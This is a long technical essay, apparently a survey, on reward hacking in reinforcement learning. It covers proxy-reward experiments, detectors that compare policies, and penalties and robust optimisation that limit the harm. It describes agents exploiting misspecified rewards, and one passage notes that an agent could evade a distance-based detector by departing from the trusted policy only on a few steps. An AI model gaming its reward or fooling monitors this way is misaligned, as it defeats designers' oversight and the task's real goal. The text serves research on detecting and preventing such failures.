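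The epidemic experiments vary both the type of error and the quantity it affects, because the numeric error concerns health and the ontological error concerns political cost. Political cost may just be the more dangerous quantity to neglect, since early lockdowns help with everything else. A better test, which the nine proxies don't include, would reduce the weight on political cost in steps to zero, then do the same for health. If the harm depended mainly on the quantity, reducing the weight on political cost would cause harm well before the weight reached zero.

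Pan and colleagues wrote these proxies to study reward hacking. Even a much longer list of such proxies would show which errors can cause harm, but would give little evidence of how often designers' accidental errors do so.

### An omission is a weight of zero

A more basic problem is whether the missing political cost is an ontological error at all. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives the weights for the epidemic task. The true reward has a weight of 10 on infections, 10 on political cost, 0.1 on keeping restrictions at a lower stage and 0.01 on changing them smoothly. The equal weights on infections and political cost don't make them equally important, since that depends on the units. The proxy is the same except that the weight on political cost is 0. The paper nevertheless follows the 2022 study and classifies the error as ontological.

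The label can make little difference to what the agent does. Suppose early restrictions have a combined health and economic cost of 0.8 and a political cost of 1, while late restrictions have a combined health and economic cost of 3 and a political cost of only 0.2. The true weight on political cost is 10.

| Weight on political cost | Type of error | Early restrictions | Late restrictions | Lower cost |
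|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 10.8 | 5.0 | Late |
| 3 | Numeric | 3.8 | 3.6 | Late |
| 2 | Numeric | 2.8 | 3.4 | Early |
| 0 | Ontological | 0.8 | 3.0 | Early |

The chosen policy changes when the weight on political cost passes 2.75. It is the same at every weight from 0 to 2, so leaving political cost out has the same effect as setting its weight to 2. The taxonomy puts these two mistakes in different classes, but nothing in the resulting policy distinguishes them. Setting the weight to 3 is also a numeric error, yet it produces the right policy.

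Substitutions can be rewritten in the same way. If the features for the merge task include both commute time and velocity, the true reward has a weight of 1 on commute time and 0 on velocity, and the proxy has the reverse. The insulin proxy likewise has all its weight on risk and none on cost. Any ontological error between two weighted sums becomes numeric if the feature list includes every quantity in either sum.

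An ontological error can also be described as a weighting error. Each stage in the epidemic simulator is a set of rules about distancing, masks, the size of gatherings and which businesses may open. Suppose a designer uses the stage to measure economic damage, and as a result a mask rule counts as much as closing the shops. If the features are the separate rules, their relative weights are wrong, but if the only feature is the stage, the error is ontological because the stage is a poor measure of economic damage. The formula gives every policy the same score under both descriptions, so the agent learns the same thing.

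The type of an error therefore depends on which list of features one takes as given, as well as on the true reward and the proxy. In most of the 2022 cases the natural list is obvious, so the labels seem to describe the errors themselves.

A weight of exactly zero still differs slightly from a tiny one mathematically. At zero, as in the earlier braking example, the agent has no reason to prefer the less unpopular policy, even to break a tie. In practice, training noise may hide the effect of a tiny weight, so this difference is a weak basis for a taxonomy.

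The remaining difference is in the designer's position. A government that surveys public opinion every week but gives it too little weight in the reward can plot the surveys, see support collapse and raise the weight. It can do the same if the weight was zero, provided that it kept the records. If a government never thought of public opinion, somebody first has to notice the backlash and find a way to measure it. How the reward can be repaired therefore depends on whether the designer is aware of the quantity and logs it, and some omissions can be repaired in the same way as wrong weights.

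Some experimental evidence supports drawing the line there. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes a method that trains an agent for the worst plausible weights on a known list of features. The method did best when agents were scored against the worst weights on that list. Its performance declined when the scoring used features of the true reward that had been missing during training. The performance of a more general version that doesn't rely on a list declined very little. Knowing the features helped an agent cope with uncertain weights, but gave much less protection against a feature that nobody had listed.

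## Why each error escapes notice: the 2022 detection test

The researchers could recognise a failed policy by computing its true reward, but a city with a newly trained traffic controller can't. Pan and colleagues therefore created a detection task, Polynomaly, in which a detector must pick out the bad policies without seeing the true reward. For comparison, it gets one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible.

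Phase transitions motivated the detection task. If a slightly larger network can stop merging and start blocking the ramp, a designer cannot rely on the good behaviour of smaller networks and needs a way to examine each new policy directly.

### Comparing two policies' actions

Polynomaly has five sets of policies. Four are the traffic sets described earlier, and the fifth has 13 policies from the epidemic proxy that leaves out political cost. Pan and colleagues averaged each epidemic policy's true reward over 32 runs of 200 steps and judged 6 of the 13 problematic.

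All the detectors treat a policy as suspicious if it acts very differently from the trusted one. To score an unknown policy, the researchers run it in the simulator and compare, at each step, how likely the two policies are to take each action. They measure the difference in two ways. If the policies take an action with probabilities p and q, the Hellinger distance is

½ Σ (√p − √q)²

summed over all the actions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence first averages the two probabilities, m = (p + q)/2, and then compares each policy with that average:

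½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

Suppose one policy accelerates with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1, and the other does the reverse. The Hellinger distance between them is 0.40 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, with natural logarithms, is 0.37. Both measures are zero if the policies are identical. They usually rise and fall together, so using one or the other in a detector makes little difference in most of the tests.

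A run produces hundreds of distances, one per step. The detectors reduce them to one score by taking either the mean or the range, which is the largest distance minus the smallest.

Pan and colleagues grade each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 100 per cent, and random guessing has one of 50. An AUROC below 50 means that the detector tends to give acceptable policies higher scores than problematic ones. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, designers can't use it to choose the score at which to flag a policy.

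### Scores on the five sets

The second column below gives the number of pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy in each set.

| Set | Pairs | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, numeric | 21 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Bottleneck, numeric | 27 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Merge, scope | 63 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merge, ontological | 112 | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
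| Epidemic, ontological | 42 | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

The mean distance did well on the numeric errors but performed close to chance on the ontological ones. The range did better than the mean on both ontological sets and worse on the other three. Every detector scored below 60 on at least one set.

The pattern is suggestive, but the samples are tiny. The numeric set for the merge road has 7 problematic policies and 3 acceptable ones, so a score of 81.0 means the detector ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly. Ranking the ten policies at random would do at least as well about 9 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives about 3 per cent for the mean distance on the bottleneck and about 1 per cent for the range on the epidemic. But the table has fifteen scores, and a few of them would look good by luck.

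Pan and colleagues also report each detector's F-1 score at the alarm threshold that maximizes it. The score combines precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) with recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags). On the numeric merge set, all three detectors reach 0.824. A detector that flagged all ten policies would get the same score, with a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1 (2 × 0.7 / 1.7 ≈ 0.824), so by this measure the three detectors added nothing on that set.

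Another weakness is that one researcher assigned the labels by comparing each policy with the others in its set. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes avoiding such judgements by building known exploits into a task, so that a program can check with certainty whether an agent has used one. The resulting labels are reliable, but they cover only the planted exploits.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) used far more data, with 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments. It reported a precision of 78.4 per cent and a recall of 81.7 per cent, so about one flag in five was a false alarm and the detectors missed a little under one case in five. Shihab sorted the failures into six categories, such as tampering with the reward and exploiting a proxy. These don't correspond to wrong weights and wrong quantities, so the study can't confirm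 that the two errors need different detectors.

### Why an average might miss an ontological error

Pan and colleagues observe that different detectors suit different tasks but don't explain the pattern. The reason may be that ontological and numeric errors spread differently over time.

An agent with a wrong weight repeatedly makes the same bad trade-off, so its actions may differ slightly from the trusted policy's throughout a run. An agent that ignores political cost may differ only at the few steps when it decides to impose restrictions. In a hypothetical run of 200 steps, the first agent might be at a distance of 0.1 from the trusted policy at every step, and the second at a distance of 0.9 on five early steps and zero on the rest.

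| | Mean distance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different at every step | 0.10 | 0 |
| Very different on five days | 0.02 | 0.9 |

If harmless variation between policies produces a mean of about 0.05, a detector that uses the mean will flag only the first agent, while one that uses the range will flag only the second.

The conjecture fits the epidemic simulator, where the agent can only raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions. Once two policies reach their preferred levels, both will mostly keep them, so their actions will look alike even if one town is in lockdown and the other isn't. The conjecture fits the blocked ramp less well. A car that refuses to merge does so at every step, and a trusted policy in the same position would presumably accelerate, so the mean distance should be large.

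The poor score on the ontological merge set may be due to the choice of trusted policy, a network with a single layer of four units. Larger networks that merge properly probably drive with more finesse, so they may differ from the trusted policy on average as much as the blocking policies do. Rescoring the set with a larger acceptable network as the trusted policy would test this.

A more basic difficulty is that small changes in action can have large consequences. Suppose a trusted policy never makes some irreversible mistake, and a new policy has a 1 per cent chance of making it at each step. The Hellinger distance between the two policies is about 0.005 per step. Yet over 270 steps, the length of Polynomaly's traffic runs, the new policy has a 93 per cent chance of making the mistake at least once.

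*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends comparing the states that policies reach instead of the actions they choose. For example, a slightly higher chance of a sharp turn can put a car on a coastal road over the cliff, in a state that the trusted policy never visits. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a robot should water tomatoes, but its proxy also rewards standing at a sprinkler. The robot that goes to the sprinkler is closer to the trusted policy in its actions than a robot that waters the tomatoes well, but farther from it in the states it visits. In experiments that included some of the 2022 simulators, distance between states predicted reward hacking much more accurately than distance between actions.

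Neither distance measures harm, however, because a policy that has found a better way to do the task will also visit unfamiliar states. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in four small grid worlds, with three policies in each: a safe one, one that exploits the proxy, and one trained on the true reward. The test subtracts a multiple of each policy's distance from the safe policy from its proxy reward, and checks whether any multiple ranks the policy trained on the true reward first. In many cases none did. If the exploit earns more proxy reward than the real improvement and is no further from the safe policy, no distance penalty can rank the improvement above it.

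### Seven problematic policies from a harmless proxy

The numeric merge set seems to use the small penalty for acceleration. That penalty did no harm as networks grew, yet 7 of the set's 10 policies are problematic. How one explains this discrepancy, noted earlier, affects how to read the detection scores.

The labels only compare policies with one another. If larger networks drove better, a set with many small networks could therefore contain seven poor policies without any reward hacking.

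Two details favour this reading. The trusted policy in this set is the largest of the five trusted networks, with two layers of 96 units. If increasing network size had caused the failures, we would expect the acceptable policies to be the small ones, and the researchers could have picked a smaller network to trust. They also note in their appendix that highly correlated pairs of proxy and true reward showed no reward hacking, and the plot labels suggest that they had the acceleration proxy in mind.

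So the seven policies were probably just bad at driving, though they may come from a proxy missing from the main list. If they were just bad at driving, the score of 81.0 on this set shows that mean distance can detect incompetent drivers, which is different from detecting agents that exploit a wrong weight. The only evidence that mean distance detects numeric errors would then be the bottleneck set, which has 3 acceptable policies. Pan and colleagues released their data, so anyone could check this by looking at the proxy rewards. A policy that exploits the proxy should score well on it, while an incompetent one should score badly on both the proxy and the true reward.

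### Proxy and true reward usually rise together

Checking a proxy against the true reward on a few occasions when someone can measure both might catch a bad proxy earlier. Pan and colleagues tested a version of this. They saved each agent twice, once less than 1 per cent of the way through training and once when its proxy reward was highest. They ran each saved version 30 times and calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards across the runs.

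The correlation was positive in most of the cases where they found reward hacking. It was lower for the trained agents than for the early ones, but still high. Of the four cases in this test, only the merge task with mean velocity as the proxy had a negative correlation. (Laidlaw and colleagues later built a definition of reward hacking on the correlation under a base policy.)

The test compares runs of one policy, but reward hacking is a difference between policies. In the earlier epidemic example, early restrictions have a combined health and economic cost of 0.8 and a true cost of 10.8, while late restrictions have costs of 3.0 and 5.0. Suppose a mild outbreak lowers all these figures by 0.3 and a severe one raises them by 0.3.

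| | Proxy cost: mild, average, severe | True cost: mild, average, severe |
|---|---|---|
| Early restrictions | 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 | 10.5, 10.8, 11.1 |
| Late restrictions | 2.7, 3.0, 3.3 | 4.7, 5.0, 5.3 |

Within each row, the proxy and true costs correlate perfectly because the runs differ only in luck, and good luck, such as a mild outbreak, tends to improve everything, including the concerns that the proxy omits. Yet the policy with the lower proxy cost has twice the true cost. To learn whether the proxy ranks policies correctly, a designer has to compare policies that behave differently, but the policy that matters does not exist before training.

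Correlation also doesn't measure how much reward an exploit would earn. The forum post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes a small experiment with Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a hidden word and sees green tiles for correct letters in the right place and yellow tiles for correct letters in the wrong place. The true reward was for solving the word in few guesses, while the proxies gave points for coloured tiles. Three versions with different weights on green and yellow had correlations of 0.67 to 0.75 with the true reward. Seven training runs on these proxies produced no lasting reward hacking, and some produced very good players.

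In the first few runs, agents had little incentive to collect tiles for their own sake, because doing so earned only 0.03 or 0.04 more than playing well. The experimenter then rewarded the total over a game instead of the average per guess, which raised the advantage to about 1.2. Agents began to collect tiles during training but had stopped by the end. The study used one small model and one random seed, so it can't show that such proxies are safe. It does suggest that designers should ask how much the best exploit would earn, because a correlation doesn't measure that.

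### What the log shows when a weight is wrong

In the earlier braking example, the designer gives harsh braking a weight of 0.2 instead of 1. A log of every feature shows the mean commute falling from 60 to 50 seconds and the number of harsh brakings rising from 10 to 30. The commutes really are shorter, and the designer expected faster driving to involve some extra braking, so the trade-off looks reasonable.

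People notice the fault only when they ask whether saving 10 seconds is worth braking harshly 20 more times. Answering that requires a judgement about the trade-off, which the log doesn't contain. The driving audit's indifference points make this kind of judgement explicit for crashes.

The log can make this judgement harder if it records each feature after multiplying it by its weight. In that case, the commute term falls from 60 to 50 and the braking term rises from 2 to 6. The increase in braking looks minor because the weight that caused the problem also shrinks the logged figure. Logging the number of brakings avoids this.

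The change can be sudden. When the penalty for lane changes was too small, Pan and colleagues saw an abrupt shift as the networks grew. But a designer who had been counting lane changes could at least have looked for that shift in the count.

### What the log shows when a quantity is wrong or missing

When the reward uses mean speed in place of commute time, the log for the earlier ramp example shows speed rising from 20 to 27 m/s. Acceleration may improve too, if the designers log it. Every logged measure improves because commute time, which gets worse, isn't logged.

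Adding commute time to the log may not be enough. If the program records a commute only when a car arrives, the log omits the car stuck on the ramp. The mean over completed trips falls from 50 to 33 seconds, while the mean over all ten cars, with the stuck car counted as 600 seconds, rises to 90. A designer who looked only at completed trips would see the mean commute time improve when the policy failed. The log needs to include every car that set out, including those still waiting.

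The epidemic agent's error is harder to detect. The larger network in the 2022 study kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, so it looks better than the smaller one on every total in its proxy reward. The political problem appears only when one plots intensive-care use and restrictions over time and sees restrictions rise while the hospital is still nearly empty.

Earlier checks can make the error harder to notice. A designer who compared mean speed with commute time while the agents still merged would find that they agreed, and might reasonably stop collecting commute time if it was harder to measure. When a larger network then blocks the ramp, the jump in proxy reward looks like a breakthrough in traffic control unless someone investigates.

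Some ontological failures are less abrupt. In the insulin task, for example, true reward fell without a sharp break. When an error is present from the start, the designer has no change to notice.

### Which checks help

| Check | If a weight is wrong | If a quantity is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Log each feature in its own units | Shows what the agent gave up and what it gained | Helps only if the log includes the deciding quantity |
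| Measure outcomes that the reward doesn't use | Adds little, unless people judge whole trips | Can show the harm directly |
| Train networks of several sizes | Shows whether the trade-off shifts as agents improve | Can bring out a sudden failure before deployment |
| Watch complete runs | Easy to miss, because the driving looks normal | Often exposes strange behaviour at once |

Logging each feature takes little effort and gives a designer most of the information needed to detect a numeric error. It helps less with unexpected errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends monitoring features such as answer length to catch known weaknesses, but describes addressing faults one at a time as unsustainable.

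An outcome measure kept out of the reward is the most direct test for an ontological error, provided it is the right measure. In the Wordle study, the share of games solved was too coarse a measure. Training had failed to produce a model that cheated, so the experimenter made one by having the model imitate a scripted tile-collector. The strongest imitator solved 64.5 per cent of its games, up from 53 per cent, so anyone who checked only that figure would have approved it. But its true reward, which also depended on speed, fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

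The same experimenter also tried to identify the cheats from logs alone, using six statistics that compare a new policy with the one that generated the logs. None of the six distinguished cheating from harmless change when the harmless policy differed from the original about as much as the cheating one did. A better measure, also taken from the logs, was the share of the new policy's guesses to which the original policy gave its minimum probability. This share was at most 5 per cent for the harmless policies, 12 per cent for one that was simply bad, and 15 or 16 per cent for the cheats. The experimenter doesn't call the measure a detector, because the study included no cheat that kept to familiar guesses and no harmless policy with systematically different preferences.

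Today's agent may be too weak to exploit a fault in the reward. Training several sizes of network takes a lot of compute, but it addresses this problem and the other checks don't. A designer could train a network larger than the one intended for use and see what it does. The designer would need another measure alongside the proxy reward, because the proxy rises whether the larger network has found a better policy or an exploit. Testing several sizes also can't rule out a failure at a size nobody tried. Designers could also vary how finely the agent controls its actions, since finer control of acceleration also lowered the true reward in the traffic experiments.

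Someone watching a run would notice the blocked ramp in a minute or two, and also the Riverraid plane that sits still at the start of the level. Rare events are harder to catch this way, since a car that crashes once in a thousand trips will probably look fine in the first twenty. Whether viewers notice an error also depends on what they have in mind, since an early lockdown looks prudent to someone who isn't thinking about voters.

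Automatic detectors could monitor far more runs than people can. Pan and colleagues suggest including a detector in the training objective, so that the agent learns to avoid behaviour that triggers it. They warn that the agent would then be optimising against the detector, which would need to be robust to this. For example, if the penalty were based on mean distance from the trusted policy, an agent could act like that policy on nearly every step and depart from it only on the few steps where doing so would increase its reward most.

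## Limiting the damage when the true reward is unknown, 2022 to 2026

A designer can detect a bad policy without knowing how to train a better one. Knowing whether a weight or a quantity in the reward is wrong would help, but a designer who knew that could usually just correct the reward. From 2022 onwards, several researchers therefore studied how far an agent can increase a proxy reward before the true reward falls, without assuming which kind of error the proxy contains. Their answers depend on how closely the two rewards agree, and over which behaviour.

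### A very strict test

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, called a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. With J for expected return, this means that there are policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

Any such pair counts, even if neither policy is optimal under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict test because nobody can predict which policies a training run will pass through.

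In one example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Where the rankings conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy puts the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
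| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy puts the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone |

The first two proxies leave rooms out, and the last two weight them wrongly. One proxy of each type is safe and the other isn't, so the type of error doesn't determine whether a proxy is safe. Roughly, a proxy can safely ignore some details if together they matter no more than the least important detail it keeps.

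Even the safe proxies stop being safe if the robot can act at random. In the first row, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.5 under both. The second robot is therefore better under the proxy but worse under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy is hackable. Suppose that a proxy and a true reward are not hackable, and that neither gives every policy the same score. Then some policy is the best under both rewards, and some policy is the worst under both. If each reward is scaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, suppose that another policy scores 0.6 under the proxy but 0.4 under the true reward. An agent that flips a fair coin at the start, then follows either the best policy or the worst one, scores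 0.5 under both. The proxy ranks this agent below the 0.6/0.4 policy and the true reward ranks it above, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is not hackable. To avoid the contradiction, every policy must have the same scaled score under both rewards, so the proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The coin-flipper has to remember how its coin landed, but the result also holds for agents without memory. An agent's return is the reward for each state-action pair multiplied by how often the agent visits that pair, summed over all pairs. If policies can vary freely, these visit frequencies can shift slightly in any direction, and some direction raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. This problem remains even among policies that score well on the proxy, but limiting the agent to a finite list of policies, such as the cleaning robot's eight fixed choices,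 avoids it.

Unlike the 2020 model of competing attributes, this result needs no assumption about diminishing returns. But the test is too strict to be much use to a designer. In a task where the agent can vary commute time and braking freely, a proxy that weights braking at 0.99 instead of 1 fails the test, although the harm would probably be negligible. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and suggest studying proxies that are approximately safe, or safe under limited optimisation.

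### The angle between two rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) studies limited optimisation. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. The paper represents each policy by its occupancy measure (how often it takes each action in each state). Each reward is then an arrow pointing towards higher-scoring policies, and the angle between two arrows measures how much the rewards disagree, from 0 degrees, where they rank all policies identically, to 180 degrees, where they rank them in reverse.

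The earlier braking example shows how the angle matters if we draw the arrows on a chart of seconds and brakings instead. The true weights are 1 and 1 and the proxy's are 1 and 0.2, so the arrows are 33.7 degrees apart. The starting policy, invented for this example, takes 70 seconds with 12 harsh brakings, and we assume the agent can reach policies A and B and any blend of the two.

| | Commute | Harsh brakings | Proxy cost | True cost |
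|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 s | 12 | 72.4 | 82 |
| Policy A | 60 s | 10 | 62 | 70 |
| Policy B | 50 s | 30 | 56 | 80 |

Training first follows the proxy's arrow from the start to A, and both costs fall. At A the agent reaches the boundary of what is possible and can't continue in that direction. It can still lower the proxy cost by moving along the boundary towards B, because that path is 74.7 degrees from the proxy's arrow. But the path is 108.4 degrees from the true arrow, and the true cost rises when that angle is more than 90 degrees.

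This gives a rule for early stopping. If the designer knows that the two rewards are at most θ degrees apart, training can safely continue while its direction is within 90 − θ degrees of the proxy's arrow. Here the limit is 56.3 degrees, so training stops at A. The rule is the same whether the proxy has a wrong weight or a wrong quantity.

The rule also has drawbacks. If the proxy happened to be exactly right, the rule would prevent a real improvement, the move to B. The designer needs a limit on an angle that involves the unknown true reward, and ordinary training algorithms don't follow the steepest path through the space of occupancy measures.

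### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

A proxy can be useful without agreeing with the true reward everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, require agreement only on the states and actions that arise under a base policy, such as a model of human driving. They call a reward a proxy if its correlation with the true reward there is positive:

r = average of [(proxy − its mean) / σ̃] × [(true − its mean) / σ]

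The average and both means are over the situations the base policy produces, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards in those situations. Reward hacking occurs if an agent optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The definition requires correlation to exclude proxies that nobody would have chosen, such as the negative of the true reward. It also requires a threshold because mediocre results might otherwise count as hacking. The base policy is a sensible threshold because a designer whose agent does worse would have been better off keeping the base policy. Whether an agent is hacking therefore depends on the base policy. In the earlier ramp example, the agent with a mean commute of 90 seconds is hacking if ordinary drivers average 50 seconds, but not if they average 100.

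The definition also covers rewards fitted to data. If a fitted reward's average squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most a fifth of the true reward's variance there, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8. The proxy can still be arbitrarily wrong in situations that the base policy never produces.

### A lower bound on the true reward

Once both rewards are standardised, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. An agent can therefore raise the proxy by raising the true reward or by seeking out situations where the remainder is high. With r = 0.8, the remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. How much the agent can gain from the remainder depends on how much its distribution of visits differs from the base policy's.

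Laidlaw and colleagues measure that departure with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ μ² / μ_base − 1

where μ is the share of time that the new policy spends in a given state taking a given action, and μ_base is the base policy's share. (Their shares count later steps slightly less, through the discount factor.) They then prove that

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the base policy. The square root is the most that the agent could have gained from the remainder alone.

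Two invented cases, both with r = 0.8, show how quickly the penalty grows. In each, the new policy visits one unusual situation more often.

| | Slight change | Blocked ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy's time in the unusual situation | 10% | 0.1% |
| New policy's time there | 20% | 50% |
| χ² | 0.11 | 249 |
| Proxy gain needed before any true gain is certain | 0.2 standard deviations | 9.5 standard deviations |

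If the first policy raises the proxy by 0.3 standard deviations, its true reward must rise by at least (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.125. The second policy would need a very large proxy gain to guarantee the same increase. If the base policy never stopped on the ramp, the bound would not guarantee any increase in true reward.

The maximum guaranteed gain is smaller for a worse proxy, even though the factor 1/r is larger, because the penalty also grows. The guaranteed gain is at most 0.5√χ² when r is 0.8 and 0.15√χ² when r is 0.3.

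The bound leads directly to a training method. Instead of the proxy alone, the agent maximises

proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²)

The penalty is zero for the base policy, so a policy that exactly maximises this quantity can't have a lower true reward than the base policy, though its true reward may be no higher. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

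### Why the penalty uses occupancy measures

Action probabilities are much easier to compare, and engineers commonly penalise changes in them. But small changes in action can have large effects, as in the earlier insulin example. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any measure of distance between action probabilities within a broad family, and any penalty strength, there is an environment where the penalised score rises while the true reward falls.

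Their proof uses a good state that the agent can leave for a bad one but never return to. If the base policy leaves with 1 per cent probability at each step, the new policy leaves with 2 per cent probability, and the discount factor is 0.99, the good state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states drops from about a half to about a third. The policies' action probabilities differ by only one percentage point, and only in the good state. Moving the discount factor closer to 1, and the leaving probabilities proportionally closer to 0, can make this difference arbitrarily small while the loss of time in the good state stays about the same. A penalty on occupancy measures measures that loss directly.

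The choice of chi-squared also matters because the more common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between how often the two policies visit a state. If the new policy visits a state 100 times as often as the base policy, the relevant term is about 4.6 for KL and about 100 for chi-squared.

A traffic simulator has too many states to count the visits to each one, so the method estimates the ratios. A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The higher the probability it assigns to a state and action having come from the new policy, the larger the penalty. Training alternates between the discriminator and the agent.

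### Results in three simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on the traffic-merge, epidemic and insulin tasks from the 2022 study (with the insulin rewards swapped, as described earlier). The figures are median true rewards over five training runs, and those for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
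| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with the best occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In all three tasks, the penalty turned a failure into an improvement on the base policy. The agent achieved about 85 per cent of the gain that training on the true reward would have given in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 21 per cent in the epidemic task. This may be because its base policy there imitates real governments and hand-written strategies, and a much better response would have to be quite different from those.

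The best epidemic result came from a KL penalty on states, ahead of the best chi-squared penalty (−10.68). Penalties on action probabilities barely improved on the base policy for the epidemic (−12.20) and not at all for insulin (−73.4). In traffic they did nearly as well as the occupancy penalty, at −1.29. Occupancy measures therefore have a clear advantage in two of the three tasks.

These results are also best cases because Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a designer outside an experiment couldn't do. In traffic, reducing λ to a quarter of its best value lowered the true reward from −1.15 to −54.35, almost as bad as having no penalty.

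In theory, setting λ equal to σ̃ should be safe for any proxy, even when r is unknown, because √(1 − r²) is never more than 1. With the chi-squared penalty on states and actions, this setting gave −1.85 in traffic and −12.20 in the epidemic, both slightly better than the base policy. For insulin it gave −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6, while a penalty on states alone gave −57.1 at the same setting. The theorem's guarantee applies only to an exact optimum, which could not fall below the base policy, so the failure must come from approximations in the practical method, such as imperfect training or a discriminator that misjudges the ratios.

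### Two traffic correlations with opposite signs

In the merge task, Pan and colleagues (2022) found a negative correlation between mean speed and the true reward, while Laidlaw and colleagues later found a positive one. The results are compatible because Pan and colleagues compared totals over whole runs, for agents being trained on the proxy, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compared single moments, with a model of human driving as the policy.

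The earlier ramp example shows how the correlation can change sign. If human drivers always merge, sometimes clumsily and sometimes smoothly, higher speed goes with shorter commutes. But a half-trained agent might merge smoothly in some runs and block the ramp in others. Blocking raises both the mean speed and the mean commute time, so across the agent's runs higher speed goes with longer commutes.

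Even under a single policy, rewards at individual moments can also give a different result from totals over a whole run. A car that has just stopped on the ramp has lost almost no time yet, and the full delay appears only in the total. The bound depends only on the correlation under the base policy, so the 2022 figure doesn't contradict it, but the figure does illustrate how quickly two rewards can stop agreeing once an agent behaves differently.

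### Training against the worst plausible reward

The occupancy penalty still relies on one proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use the proxy to infer a set of possible true rewards. Their agent looks for the policy with the highest possible value for its lowest score across the set. They define two such sets.

The broader set contains every reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. This definition does not refer to features, so the set includes rewards that use the proxy's features with different weights, and rewards that depend on commute time, political cost or something nobody has thought of. It therefore allows for both numeric and ontological errors, provided that the value of r is right.

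The narrower set contains only weighted sums of known features, with unknown, nonnegative weights. It matches numeric misspecification, where the designer has listed the right quantities and knows whether each is good or bad, but is unsure how much each one counts. It covers a quantity the designer forgot only if that quantity is on the list of features.

For the broader set, Liu, Sun and Zheng find the worst reward with a formula. Let P be the new policy's proxy gain in standard deviations. In the worst case, its true gain, also in standard deviations, is

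rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

This formula is close to the earlier bound but tighter. For the slight change in the invented example (r = 0.8, P = 0.3, χ² = 0.11), the earlier bound guarantees a gain of 0.125 and this formula guarantees 0.153. The worst-case reward is low in situations that the new policy visits more often than the base policy does. For the narrower set, a program solves for the worst-case weights during training.

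Liu, Sun and Zheng also found that the earlier program's discriminator needed more training in the traffic task. Its loss stayed near 1.4, which is what it would get by guessing, but fell below 0.2 with many more updates per round. (Laidlaw and colleagues had checked their discriminator against exact values in the insulin task, where it was accurate.) The comparison below therefore includes the occupancy penalty with both the original and the longer discriminator training.

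### Guaranteed and actual gains

The first column of figures below gives the true reward. The other three give the score, in standard deviations, under the worst reward in a set. The second column uses the broader set, the third uses the worst weights on the proxy's own features, and the fourth uses the worst weights on the true reward's features, one of which was missing during training. The base policy scores 0 in these three columns because every reward in the sets is defined to average zero under it.

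| Task and method | True reward | Worst reward of any form | Worst weights, proxy's features | Worst weights, true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: base policy | −1,004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occupancy penalty | −666 | −19,600 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| Occupancy penalty, longer discriminator training | −799 | −13,500 | −0.44 | −0.45 |
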